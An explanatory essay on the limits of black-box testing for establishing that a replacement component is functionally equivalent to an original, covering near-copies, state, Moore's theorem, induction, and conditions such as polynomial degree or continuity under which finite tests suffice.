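# Whether matching inputs and outputs can show that a replacement does the same job as the original

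## What is claimed when a replacement is called functionally equivalent?

Two components are functionally equivalent if one can replace the other without changing what the larger system does. Engineers, doctors and philosophers all make claims of this kind, often on the grounds that the old and new parts gave the same outputs when given the same inputs. The conclusion is sometimes right, but it goes well beyond what the comparison shows.

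The functions f(x) = x + 1 and g(x) = (x² − 1)/(x − 1) agree at every number except x = 1. The top of the fraction factors into (x + 1)(x − 1), and cancelling x − 1 leaves x + 1. A tester who tries 2, 3 and 10 gets 3, 4 and 11 from both. At x = 1, f gives 2, but g has no value because the fraction becomes 0/0. Athabasca University's *Introduction to Calculus I* gives the usual rule that two functions are equal only if they have the same domain (the set of inputs at which a function has a value) and the same value at every point of it, so f and g are different functions. *Limit of a Function and Limit Laws*, a set of lecture notes from East Tennessee State University, uses the same pair and adds a third function that matches them everywhere except at x = 1, where its value is 1. This third function is a worse replacement for f than g is, because a program that evaluates g at 1 will probably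 halt with an error, whereas one that evaluates the third function will get a wrong number and keep running.

Whether the difference matters depends on which inputs the surrounding program supplies. If the program supplies only whole numbers from 2 upwards, g is as good as f. If someone later edits the program to count from 1, g fails on the first call, even though g has not changed.

Claims of functional equivalence can matter a good deal. In engineering, Hsu (2011) asks in *Comparing State Machines* whether a system will still work correctly after a Cortex-M4 replaces its Cortex-M3 processor core. In medicine, surgeons have replaced the hearts of vertebrates with artificial pumps, and Cummins (1975) notes in *Functional Analysis* that circulation and life continued. In philosophy of mind, Chalmers (1995) imagines in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that a person's neurons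 are swapped for silicon chips, and argues that the person's conscious experience would stay the same.

### The terms

A *black box* is a system known only through its inputs and outputs. In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) specify that the tester has no knowledge of the hardware, algorithms or data structures inside. The term therefore describes the tester's position more than the system itself, so the same chip can be a black box to a customer but not to its designers. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby (1956) imagines a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter does nothing and hears a steady hum, then flips a switch and the note rises an octave, then hits a button by accident and the box gets 20°C hotter. Ashby calls the running record of inputs and outputs a protocol, and he argues that all the knowledge anyone can get from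 such a box comes from recoding the protocol.

The *interface* is the full list of inputs a component can receive and outputs it can send, including timing and side effects where they matter. It specifies what to record, which calling something a black box leaves open. Whoever writes the list can leave things off it. An experimenter who recorded only sounds would have missed the rise in temperature. Ashby's example is a pendulum, which has a length and a position but also a mass, a temperature, an electric conductivity, some bacterial contamination and so on without end. Nobody studies all of these; people pick the variables relevant to an interest they already have. The simplest model in Torabi Dashti and Basin treats a system as a set of input-output pairs, and they note that it does not distinguish between two systems that produce the same pairs when one runs faster. Ignoring speed in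 this way is harmless for a tax table but could be fatal for an airbag.

*State* is what a component retains from past inputs that can change its later outputs. The interface covers what crosses the component's boundary, while state stays inside between inputs. Ashby's pendulum example shows why the concept is needed. An experimenter pulls a pendulum 30° to one side and releases it. A quarter of a second later it is at 10°, and after another quarter it is at −24°. If the experimenter instead holds the pendulum at 10° and releases it, it is at 3° a quarter of a second later. The results from 10° differ because the pendulum was already moving when it reached that position in the first run. Recording velocity as well as position resolves the contradiction.

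State also changes what it means to try every input, which for a component with state has to mean trying every sequence of inputs. Lecture slides from the University of Pavia define state as an encoding of everything in the past that affects reactions to current or future inputs. They give the example of an edge detector, a machine that reads a stream of 0s and 1s and outputs 1 whenever the stream has just changed. It always outputs 0 on the first bit, since there is nothing yet to compare that bit with. Suppose a tester resets the machine before each trial and feeds it one bit. Both possible trials give 0, so they can't distinguish a working edge detector from a faulty one that always outputs 0.

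With those in hand, the relations between an original and its replacement are easier to keep apart.

*Tested agreement* means that two components gave the same outputs on the inputs tried. Unlike the earlier terms, it relates two components, and it can be checked in the test records. f and g have tested agreement on 2, 3 and 10.

*Total input-output equivalence* means that two components give the same outputs on every possible input or sequence of inputs. Unlike tested agreement, it covers inputs that nobody tried. The functions f and g are not totally equivalent because they differ at x = 1. A component like g, which matches the original on almost all inputs, or on all typical ones, but not on every input, is a *near-copy*. Total equivalence depends on the interface, meaning which inputs are permitted and which outputs count. For example, f and g are totally equivalent if x = 1 is not a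 permitted input. Two programs that return identical answers may not be totally equivalent if running time counts as an output.

*Functional equivalence* means that one component can replace the other without changing the larger system's behavior in the specified respects. It is therefore defined relative to a system, whereas an engineer can in principle establish total input-output equivalence for two parts on a bench.

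*Functional organisation* is the pattern of internal states and causal links by which a system turns inputs into outputs, whereas functional equivalence concerns what a part contributes to the system around it. Chalmers specifies a functional organisation by listing components, the states each can be in, and the rules for how each component's state depends on earlier states and inputs, and how outputs depend on those states. He leaves open what the components are made of, so neurons and silicon could in principle share an organisation. How much organisation two systems share depends on how finely one divides them. A coarse division might split a brain into just its two hemispheres. Chalmers divides systems finely enough to determine how the whole would behave, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for the brain.

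Two systems with the same organisation at that level of detail, and in corresponding states, will therefore behave alike, but systems that behave alike may be organised differently. Ashby gives the example of a circuit that has to conduct only when two relays are both energised. Wiring one contact from each relay in series achieves this, but so do indefinitely many other networks, a result he credits to Claude Shannon. An experimenter who knows only when the circuit conducts cannot tell which network it uses.

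### A mapping and a job

Claims of functional equivalence are needlessly confusing because people switch between two meanings of "function". In mathematics, a function is a set of ordered pairs, each consisting of an input and its output. *Behavior versus structure*, an essay from research on the foundations of agency, points out that this definition leaves out how each output is produced. By this definition, x + x and 2x are the same function. Quicksort and bubble sort use quite different procedures to put a list in order, but they also have the same behaviour, since both turn any given list into the same sorted one.

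When a biologist says that the kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, "function" means a job (the example is from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*). Cummins's account of jobs fits replacement best. He holds that a part's function is a capacity of the part that helps explain some capacity of the system containing it. The heart functions as a pump because its ability to pump helps explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes around the body. The heart also makes a noise, but the noise does not help explain this, so making noise is not its function in that system.

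Cummins allows that if some psychological capacity turned out to depend on the heart's regular thumping, the heart would function as a noise-maker relative to an explanation of that capacity. A silent artificial pump would then be equivalent to the heart for circulation but not for that psychological capacity. Anyone who calls a replacement functionally equivalent without naming the capacity has therefore made an incomplete claim.

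There are rival accounts of function. Craver, in *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, credits Cummins with capturing one important sense of "function", which leaves room for others. Millikan (2021) sets her own notion of "proper functions" beside his and calls arguments over the one correct analysis pointless. People also use "function" to mean what a designer intended a thing to do. Cummins sets that use aside because a device can have the purpose of preventing accidents but be unable to prevent any. His choice seems right for replacement, since a buyer who fits a new part needs to know what it can do in the machine, whatever its stated purpose.

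Components with the same mapping can do different jobs. Cummins notes, for example, that stirring has different functions in different recipes, and at different points in the same recipe. Components with different mappings can also do the same job, as f and g do in a program that counts from 2. A tester who compares outputs is comparing mappings, but the person relying on the replacement usually cares about the job.

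### The inference, step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning from matching outputs to a safe replacement runs like this:

1. The replacement matched the original on the inputs tried.
2. So it matches the original on all inputs.
3. So it does the same job in the system.
4. So whatever depended on the original is preserved.

In practice people tend to say the first line and the last and skip what lies between. Each line needs evidence of its own.

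The protocol is good evidence that the replacement matches the original on the inputs tried, so long as the tester recorded everything on the interface. This still involves some judgement, because, as Ashby points out, nobody can run the same experiment twice, only another one that differs from it in ways people agree to neglect.

Matching outputs on a sample of inputs does not by itself show that a replacement matches the original on all inputs. A sample of behaviour shows that a system does certain things, but Torabi Dashti and Basin stress that a tester cannot infer from it that the system does nothing else. That inference requires an exhaustive sample, and black-box testing alone cannot establish that a sample is exhaustive. If the tester knows nothing else about the component, then for any finite set of tests, some near-copy could pass them all and still behave differently on an untested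 input. Ruling out such near-copies requires knowledge of the component itself, such as that it accepts only a short list of inputs or that its construction limits how it could behave on untested ones.

To show that a replacement does the same job, one has to know which inputs the larger system will send, what it does with the outputs, how soon it needs them, and whether it depends on the part in some way the interface doesn't include. Running the whole system and watching it may not be enough. Cummins observes that his left kidney is not normally necessary for clearing waste from his blood, because the right one can manage. If a surgeon replaced a patient's left kidney with an inert lump, blood tests would look normal, and the lump would seem functionally equivalent to a kidney until the right kidney failed. A claim that a replacement does the same job therefore has to state the circumstances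 it covers, as well as the respects in which the replacement matches the original.

The inference to all inputs and the inference to the same job can fail separately. In the program that counts from 2, g does the job even though it doesn't match f on all inputs. An engineer who knows that the program never sends a 1 can reach the third line without the second. The opposite failure occurs when a component matches on every input but the system still fails. If a slow sorting program replaces a fast one, it returns the same sorted list for every input, but the answers may arrive too late for a system that has to act within a tenth of a second. One could fairly reply that running time belonged on the interface from the start, so the two programs were never totally equivalent. But recognizing that time belongs there takes knowledge of the system that comparing answers does not provide. Some philosophers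 would raise a harder case, a lookup table that stores every answer in advance and works nothing out, where the dispute is over whether the job included working out the answers.

How hard the last line is to check depends on what relied on the original. For the artificial pump this is fairly easy, because doctors can see whether the blood still moves and the patient still lives. It is much harder for Chalmers's chips. He stipulates in his thought experiment that each chip has the right input-output function, and that the brain therefore keeps its functional organisation. To conclude that experience is also unchanged, he needs the further principle that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has the same conscious experiences. He defends this principle by arguing that the alternatives have implausible consequences, but says that this falls short of proof. Some of his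 opponents think consciousness needs the right biochemistry. Both sides expect the person with the chips to behave exactly as before, so more matching outputs would not change either side's mind.

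## Why can a finite set of tests not rule out a near-copy?

A tester who gets 3, 4 and 11 from the inputs 2, 3 and 10 may reasonably guess that the component computes f(x) = x + 1. But g, with its gap at x = 1, gives the same three answers, as do many other functions that are easy to write down.

### Two constructions

Let h be a function on the whole numbers that equals f everywhere except at 48,211, where its value is 0. As a program, h needs one extra line, which checks for 48,211 before adding. A tester who tries a million other inputs will get the right answer every time. The same method works for any original and any finite list of tests that omits at least one permitted input, because the near-copy can give a different output at an omitted input and match the original everywhere else.

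Once a list of tests is fixed, some near-copy passes it, but it does not follow that a single near-copy passes every list. The near-copy h, for example, fails as soon as anyone tries 48,211. A tester can therefore rule out any particular near-copy she thinks of and still be unable to rule out all of them.

In h, the odd exception is in the replacement, but sometimes it is in the original. In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. A replacement program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 agrees with the original on every year from 1901 to 2099, because 2000 is divisible by 400, but it is wrong for 1900 and 2100. This near-copy is shorter and simpler than the original, and a programmer could easily write it by mistake.

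The second construction has no special case in it at all. Call the tested points x₁ to xₘ, choose any number c other than zero, and let

p(x) = f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₘ).

At each tested point one of the brackets is zero, so the whole product is zero and p equals f. At every other point none of the brackets is zero, so p differs from f. For the tests 2, 3 and 10 the formula is p(x) = x + 1 + c(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 10), which gives these values:

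| x | f(x) | p(x) with c = 1 | p(x) with c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (tested) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 (tested) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 (tested) | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | −16 | 1.982 |
| 4 | 5 | −7 | 4.988 |
| 100 | 101 | 855,641 | 956.54 |

With c = 0.001, a tester who reads outputs to the nearest tenth would see no error at 1 or 4 either, though at 100 the answer is more than nine times too big. A suitable c can also give p any output at a chosen untested point. For example, c = −1 makes p(1) equal 20. A fourth test at x = 4 would distinguish p from the original, but multiplying the product by (x − 4) gives a new function that passes all four tests.

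Because p agrees with f only on the tested inputs, it is not, strictly speaking, even a near-copy of f unless the tests happen to include all the typical inputs. So a component can pass every test and still be wrong on nearly all inputs.

### Counting what is left

A component that answers yes or no to each of N possible inputs could compute any of 2^N functions, because each input has two possible answers. Testing a new input fixes the answer for that input and so halves the number of candidates. After tests on m different inputs, 2^(N−m) functions are still consistent with the results.

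A component that reads eight on-off switches and gives one of two outputs has 256 possible inputs. After a tester tries 200 of them, 2^56 candidates (about 72 quadrillion) still fit the results. One of these matches the original everywhere, and another 56 differ from it at exactly one setting of the switches. After 255 tests, two candidates remain, and only the last test can rule out the wrong one. With N possible inputs and k possible outputs, k^(N−m) candidates remain after m tests, so the number is even larger when there are more than two outputs.

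By this count, the tests also give no reason to predict one output over the other at an untested setting. Exactly half of the surviving candidates output yes there, because each one that does can be paired with another that outputs no there and matches it at every other setting.

### Components with state

The count above is for a component without state. If the component has state, a candidate has to specify an output for every sequence of inputs, and there are far more sequences than single inputs.

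A component that reads one bit at a time and answers yes or no after each can receive 2,097,150 different sequences of one to twenty bits. A run of twenty bits tests the full sequence and its nineteen shorter beginnings, so a thousand runs test at most 20,000 sequences. At least 2,077,150 remain untested, and because the answer to each could be yes or no, at least 2^2,077,150 possible components fit the test results. If the component can read sequences of any length, no amount of time is enough to test them all.

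The record also depends on the component's starting state. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes a machine with three states, each of which emits a 0 or a 1. Given the inputs a, a, b, the machine produces 0011, 0100 or 1000, depending on its starting state. A tester who did not know this might think she had tested three different machines.

In 1956, Edward Moore proved that for any finite-state machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have produced the same outputs but that some further experiment could distinguish from the first. Such an experiment, which Calude and colleagues call a "Moore experiment", consists of feeding the machine a finite sequence of inputs and observing its outputs.

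The last condition makes Moore's theorem interesting because the machines it concerns do behave differently, on inputs that the experimenter did not try. Ashby's relay networks, by contrast, differ inside but conduct at the same times, so no experiment on their inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

The proof constructs a second machine that matches the original throughout the experiment and differs afterwards. Suppose the original machine M has n states, each of which emits a 0 or a 1, and the experiment uses at most L inputs. The second machine, M′, counts its inputs and copies M for the first L. From the next input onwards, it ignores what it receives, emits 0 n times in a row, and then emits 1. The experiment ends before M′ stops copying M, so both machines produce the same record. This holds even if the experimenter chooses each input based on earlier outputs or runs several copies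 of the machine side by side, because she sees the same outputs at each step and so makes the same choices.

No starting state makes M behave like M′. Suppose M receives the same input symbol repeatedly. To emit n 0s and then a 1 without repeating a state, M would need n + 1 states, but it has only n. So M must return to some state during the run of 0s. Since the input never changes, M then repeats the same loop forever and never emits the 1. An experiment of L + n + 1 identical inputs is therefore enough to tell the two machines apart.

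M′ is much larger than M. If M has 4 states and the experiment is 20 inputs long, M′ needs 89 states. Someone who already knew that the component had, for example, at most 10 states could rule out M′ without testing for it. A finite set of tests can be enough when the number of states has a known limit.

A hard-to-find difference can also require much less memory, as in a combination lock. For example, a replacement controller for an electronic keypad could behave exactly like the original until someone enters one particular sequence of twelve digits, and from then on open for any code. To do this, it only has to track how far through the sequence the user has got, from 0 to 12. At one keypress a second, a tester would need about 31,700 years to try all 10^12 sequences, even if she overlapped them perfectly so that each new keypress completed a new sequence. She would get no hints, because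 eleven correct digits followed by a wrong one produce the same response as twelve wrong ones. If she resets the controller after every four-digit code, she will never enter twelve digits in a row and so cannot find the difference.

### Turing's program

In 1950 Alan Turing described a small program he had set up on the computer at Manchester. It used 1,000 units of storage and, given any sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the program's output for an untried number.

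Turing was answering critics who held that human behaviour does not follow laws. He argued that failing to find such laws is poor evidence that there are none. If observation reliably revealed them, someone who watched a simple machine should be able to work out its rule in a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". He thought his own program was a counterexample.

There are about 10^16 sixteen-digit numbers, and testing them all at two seconds each would take some 600 million years. A thousand years of testing would cover fewer than two in every million.

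Turing's challenge differs from the counting argument because he told his readers that the program was small. If each of its 1000 units of storage holds one binary digit, it could be any of at most 2^1000 programs. A sixteen-figure reply carries about 53 binary digits of information, so around nineteen replies might in principle be enough to rule out all but one program. But nobody could check 2^1000 programs one at a time, so a tester could have enough evidence to identify the program and still have no practical way to find it.

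Cryptographers later made this idea precise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that a number generator is cryptographically secure if no polynomial-time method (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can predict its next bit appreciably better than guessing. Researchers conjecture that such generators exist but have not proved it. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey of the theory of learning from examples, describes a similar result for functions. There are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions on n binary digits, but a "pseudo-random" family contains only 2^n of them, each quick to compute. Under suitable assumptions about which problems are hard, results of this kind show that no efficient learner whose hypotheses are quick to evaluate can learn such a family, even given that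 the function belongs to it.

Someone testing a replacement is in a slightly better position than Turing's challenger, because she can run both the original and the replacement and compare their replies without predicting either. But this helps only with the inputs she tries. To say anything about the others, she needs to know something about how the two components work, and Turing's example suggests that she may be unable to learn this from their replies, even when the components are simple.

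### What a sample can show

The best-known statement of the limits of testing is computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. He derives this from the number of possible inputs. His university had installed a machine with circuitry for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, they would take more than 10,000 years. The machine will therefore perform hardly any of them in its lifetime, but its users still need all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which few they will use.

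Dijkstra's figure is out of date. A processor that did a billion multiplications a second would finish testing every pair of inputs in about seven months. For two 64-bit numbers it would need about 10^22 years, so his point still holds for larger components, but it depends on the number of inputs. The newsletter post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* treats the remark as an exaggeration, because a function with finitely many inputs can be tested on all of them, and even with infinitely many, tests show that there are no bugs at the inputs tested.

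Torabi Dashti and Basin disagree with both halves of that reply, at least for a true black box. They argue that the size of the input set is irrelevant. In their model, a system may have more than one possible output for the same input. Suppose a tester sees a component return 0 for input 0 and 1 for input 1. Torabi Dashti and Basin's imaginary "chaos" system, which can give any output for any input, could have produced the same record. So the tester cannot conclude that the component returns its input unchanged, or even that it would return 0 for input 0 a second time.

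More tests do not help, because the chaos system could have produced any record at all, including an infinitely long one. An even smaller case makes the point. A box has one button and one lamp, and the lamp has shone green on each of a thousand presses. There is only one input, and the tester has tried it a thousand times. She still cannot exclude a box that shows red now and then. (How rarely it would have to show red to escape notice is a matter for statistics.)

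Whether testing can verify or refute a requirement depends on the kind of requirement. Torabi Dashti and Basin separate obligations, which require a system to exhibit some behaviour, from prohibitions, which forbid it. Adding behaviours to a system never breaks an obligation, and removing behaviours never breaks a prohibition. Since a sample never shows that a behaviour is absent, a tester can verify an obligation or refute a prohibition, but cannot refute an obligation or verify a prohibition. Their example of an obligation is that a magic 8-ball, a fortune-telling toy, must be able to answer "ask again later". Seeing that answer once proves that the toy meets the obligation.

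Dijkstra's remark therefore holds for bugs that are forbidden behaviours, which testing can reveal but never rule out, even with infinitely many tests. When the bug is a missing behaviour, the reverse is true, and testing can show that the program has the behaviour but never that it lacks it. Torabi Dashti and Basin use this to explain why fuzz testing, in which a tool runs a program on many generated inputs, is so poor at detecting that developers forgot to include a feature.

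A claim that two components are totally equivalent requires that, for each input, the replacement can give the original's output and never gives any other. The second requirement forbids every wrong output, so no amount of testing can verify it, though a single wrong output refutes it. A replacement that fails only by never answering some input is harder to catch, because a tester who has waited an hour can't know that the answer won't arrive in the next minute. Engineers avoid this problem by setting a time limit on the interface and treating a missed deadline as a wrong output.

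### Assuming determinism

A tester can learn more from each test if she can assume that the component is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. One trial then shows what the component will always output for that input. Torabi Dashti and Basin observe that engineers constantly rely on this assumption. If a program handles an empty list correctly once, the test engineer concludes that it always will. If the tester also assumes that the component always produces an output, a wrong output for some input shows that the component will never produce the right one for that input, so she can refute obligations as well.

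The newsletter post is right that, for a deterministic component with no state and few inputs, trying every input establishes total equivalence. The number of inputs still matters, because assuming determinism excludes the chaos system but not h, p or any of the candidates in the count, which are all deterministic.

Black-box tests cannot verify the assumption that a system is deterministic, because determinism is a prohibition. It forbids the system to give two different outputs for the same input. Torabi Dashti and Basin recommend that testers either justify the assumption by examining the source code or wiring, or report it with their results as untested. Examining the code can be hard. In a concurrent program, where several parts run at once, the results may depend on the scheduler, the software that decides when each part runs, and testers often cannot inspect the scheduler.

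For some components the assumption is false. Torabi Dashti and Basin compare a coffee machine, which should produce coffee whenever someone inserts a coin, with a slot machine, which should produce a winning combination only sometimes. The coffee machine is faulty if it takes a coin and produces no coffee, but even a long series of losses doesn't show that the slot machine is faulty. A slot machine that can never pay out will therefore pass any number of tests. Testers of such systems sometimes assume instead that repeating a test some number of times will show them everything the system can do on that test. This might be reasonable if the system makes its choices by something like a fair coin toss, but that is again a claim about how the system works internally.

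State makes it easy to misjudge whether a component is deterministic. The keypad controller with the secret sequence is deterministic because the same keypresses after a reset always have the same result. But a tester who treated each four-digit code as a separate input might see it reject a code on Monday and accept the same code on Tuesday. A tester should therefore assume determinism only for whole sequences of inputs from a known starting point. If she assumes it for single inputs, she will wrongly conclude from one successful trial that the controller always responds to that code in the same way.

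### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman introduced the best-known philosophical version of these constructions in the 1950s. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Like f and h, the hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue match on every case checked, but they disagree about emeralds first examined after the date.

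Goodman argued that "grue" seems rigged, with a date hidden in its definition, only because of the language we start from. If "bleen" is defined by swapping green and blue in the definition of "grue", a person who grew up with those two words would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. To that person, "green" would seem rigged. Goodman concluded that we should favour "green" because of its history, since people have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue". Even if one rejects that conclusion, his argument makes it hard to justify dismissing h because of its extra line, and in the leap-year example the rule with the extra condition is the correct one.

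In a 1982 example, Saul Kripke defines "quus" so that x quus y is x + y when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose a person has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic asks what makes it true that by "plus" she had always meant addition rather than quus, since all her past answers fit both. If she had meant quus, she should now say 5. A component that computed quus would agree with an adder on the 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56 and on no others. It would do the job perfectly in a program that adds up pairs of dice.

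The replacement problem is easier than Kripke's in one respect. His sceptic claims that no fact about a person's behaviour or mind settles which function she meant. With a component, some fact usually does settle what it will do at 68 and 57, and someone could find that fact by opening the case. Kripke extended the doubt to machines, arguing that real adding machines break down and run out of digits, so which of their outputs count as correct depends on what the designer intended. But someone comparing a replacement with an original doesn't have to say what either machine was meant to compute. The replacement is judged against what the original does, including its faults if necessary, and the tester lacks only information that she could in principle get.

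### Does the argument prove too much?

One objection to the argument about near-copies is that it would also undermine most of science. Nobody has tested every piece of copper, yet everyone expects the next piece to conduct electricity. If a finite record never supports a conclusion about untried cases, that expectation is groundless, and so is most of science. According to this objection, the expectation clearly isn't groundless, so the argument about near-copies must be flawed.

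Induction does not need to rule out every alternative, only to make some conclusions much more probable than others. But if all the candidates are equally likely, matching outputs do not achieve even that. In the count of yes-or-no functions, half of the surviving candidates answer yes at any untested input, so after 200 matching outputs the chance of a match on the next new input is still one half, as it was before testing began. The "No Free Lunch" theorems in machine learning generalise this. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) summarises them as showing that, in an ultimate and abstract sense, no learning algorithm is better than any other. A method that does well on some possible functions does correspondingly badly on the rest.

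So the objector is right that induction would also fail if it relied on a record of past cases alone. But people also rely on what they already believe. They expect the next piece of copper to conduct because they believe that conductivity depends on what a metal is made of, and that pieces of copper are made of the same thing. Given those beliefs, a few pieces can be evidence about all the others. If someone takes three coins from a purse and all three date from 2019, she has little reason to expect the same date on the fourth, even though three pieces of copper that conduct would give her good reason to expect a fourth to conduct.

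Testers know much more about some replacements than others, and this affects how much matching outputs can show. If the replacement is a second chip made to the same design as the first, the tester knows that the two share a circuit, so she is checking for manufacturing faults. If another company wrote the replacement from scratch, having seen only the specification, the same thousand matching outputs would support a much weaker conclusion.

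Torabi Dashti and Basin mention uniformity and regularity assumptions, which allow a tester to generalise from a limited number of inputs to all or a large part of the input domain. Under a uniformity assumption, a program that is right on one input of a certain class is right on the whole class. Under a regularity assumption, a program that is right on all inputs up to a certain size is right on larger ones too. Either assumption may be reasonable in a given case, but it can also be false in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a tester who assumed that a program right on one year divisible by 4 is right on all such years might test only 2024 and pass the faulty leap-year program.

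Another reason to make the assumptions explicit for components is that a program, unlike copper, may have been shaped by the tests it passes. A developer often edits a program until it passes, and a purchaser sees only the version that did. In the extreme case, a program could pass a published set of tests every time by storing the correct answers and doing nothing else. The same results are better evidence if the tester chose the inputs after the developer had finished the program.

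Our background knowledge about metals rests on earlier inductions, which rest on others, and nothing here explains how the series starts. That problem applies to all induction. Someone who trusts induction completely can still ask which fact about this particular component makes its tested inputs a good guide to the untested ones. The answer for copper is so familiar that nobody bothers to state it, but for a replacement part someone has to supply the answer from outside the test record.

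Dijkstra drew much the same conclusion from his multiplier. He wrote that if nobody can convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, the only hope is to take its structure into account.

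## What must be known about a component for finite tests to settle the matter?

Dijkstra advised looking at a mechanism's structure, but a tester doesn't always need to know all of it. A single fact, such as the number of possible inputs or the size of the component's memory, may rule out every replacement that could pass her tests yet differ from the original in untested cases.

### Trying every input

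For a deterministic component with no state, trying every permitted input is enough, but each extra binary digit of input doubles the work. At a billion tests a second, the times are:

| Binary digits of input | Number of inputs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 66 microseconds |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 48 | 281 trillion | 3.3 days |
| 64 | 18 quintillion | 585 years |

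A square-root routine that takes one 32-bit number is easy to test on every possible input, but testing a division routine that takes two would occupy one machine for roughly 600 years. A thousand machines working together would finish in about seven months, but ten more bits of input would bring the time back to roughly 600 years.

This method fails when the list of inputs is incomplete. On most processors, the result of a square root also depends on the rounding mode, a setting that makes the processor round up, down, towards zero or to the nearest value. A tester who never changes the setting has tried only a quarter of the cases. Testing the rest would take 13 more seconds, but she could not tell from her 4.3 billion matching outputs that she had missed them.

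### Polynomials

Suppose the tester knows that the original and the replacement both compute polynomials of degree at most d, meaning that neither contains a power of x higher than x^d. The difference between them is also a polynomial of degree at most d. Such a polynomial is zero at no more than d inputs unless it is zero everywhere. So if the two components match at d + 1 different inputs, they match at every input.

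The polynomial p from the previous section matched f(x) = x + 1 at 2, 3 and 10, but it contained an x³ term. If the tester knows that the replacement is a polynomial of degree at most 2, she can exclude p, and the same three matches prove that the replacement computes x + 1 for every number. If she is wrong and the degree can be 3, the three matches don't determine the replacement's output for any other input.

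She also needs exact outputs. If she reads them only to the nearest tenth, each could be off by up to 0.05, and a replacement of degree 2 that seems to match at x = 2, 3 and 10 could be wrong by as much as 126 at x = 100.

A polynomial in several variables can be zero at infinitely many points without being zero everywhere. For example, xy is zero wherever x or y is. A tester who chose her points badly could therefore go on forever without finding a difference between two polynomials, but she can avoid this by choosing points at random. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma applies to two different polynomials whose difference has total degree at most d (the largest sum of exponents in any one term). If the tester draws each variable's value independently and uniformly from a finite set S, the chance that the polynomials match at that point is at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of values in S.

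Suppose the original computes (x + y)² and the replacement computes x² + y². Their difference, 2xy, has degree 2. If the tester draws x and y at random from the ten numbers 0 to 9, she misses the difference whenever either is 0, which happens for 19 of the 100 pairs. The lemma's upper bound on the chance of a miss is 2/10, or 20%. If she draws from 0 to 999 instead, the bound is 0.2%, and the chance that three independently drawn pairs all miss the difference is below 8 in a billion.

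The tester doesn't have to guess what the mistake might be. For two polynomials of degree 10 in five variables, testing every point on a grid with 11 values for each variable would show for certain whether they are equal, but this takes 161,051 tests. Three random tests, with each variable's value drawn from a million possibilities, would leave at most a 1 in 10^15 chance of missing a difference.

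Random testing works so well here because two different polynomials of low degree can agree on only a small fraction of the numbers in a large range. The remaining chance of error comes from the tester's random choice of numbers, so its limit holds even if the supplier is trying to deceive her, provided he can't predict which numbers she will pick.

The lemma requires a number system in which a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Ordinary numbers meet this condition, but a computer's 32-bit whole numbers do not, because they wrap round to 0 at 2^32. In 32-bit arithmetic, x + 1 and x + 1 + 2^31·x agree for every even x, since 2^31 times an even number is a multiple of 2^32. Both have degree 1, so two tests would be enough if the lemma applied, but a tester who used only even numbers would never find the difference.

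Someone normally has to read the program to get a limit on the degree. If the program consists only of additions and multiplications, each multiplication can at most double the degree, so a program with five multiplications has degree at most 32. A program like h, which checks for the input 48,211, is outside this class because it contains a branch.

### Continuous functions

Analogue parts such as amplifiers and temperature sensors take continuously varying inputs, and engineers usually expect a small change in input to cause only a small change in output. If a component's function is continuous, it cannot match f everywhere except for a jump at a single point.

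A continuous replacement for f can still have a narrow spike. It might rise to 1,000 above the correct value and fall back between 2.549 and 2.551, and a tester who used inputs with one decimal place would miss the spike.

If we know how fast the outputs of a component and its replacement can change with their input, a finite number of tests can limit how much the two differ between the tested inputs. Suppose neither a temperature sensor nor its replacement can change its output by more than 2 millivolts per degree. The difference between them then changes by at most 4 millivolts per degree. If they match at 20° and at 20.5°, they can differ by at most 1 millivolt between those temperatures, at the midpoint. If they match at 201 temperatures spaced half a degree apart from 0° to 100°, they therefore agree to within 1 millivolt across that whole range.

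That falls short of total equivalence, but it may be enough for functional equivalence if differences below a millivolt do not affect the surrounding system. The number of tests grows in proportion to the precision required, so a limit of 0.01 millivolts would take about 20,000. It grows much faster with the number of inputs. For a component with ten inputs, testing every combination of 201 values per input would take over three million years at a billion tests a second.

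The slope limit may hold for the original sensor but not for its replacement. If the new sensor contains a digital chip that corrects each reading using a stored table, one corrupted entry could make the output jump by 50 millivolts at 37.2° and nowhere else.

Analyticity is a much stronger form of smoothness. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals the sum of a convergent power series. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are all analytic. By the identity theorem, two analytic functions on the same interval agree throughout it if they agree at infinitely many points that cluster around some point inside it. For example, if the interval contains 0 and 1, agreement at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is enough, because these points cluster around 0.

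Two analytic functions can agree at infinitely many points and still differ elsewhere if those points stay apart. For example, x + 1 and x + 1 + sin(πx) agree at every whole number but differ by 1 at x = 2.5. Functions that are smooth but not analytic can differ even if they agree on a whole interval. The function that is 0 for x ≤ 0 and e^(−1/x) for x > 0 can be differentiated any number of times, and it matches the constant function 0 at every negative input, but it equals about 0.37 at x = 1.

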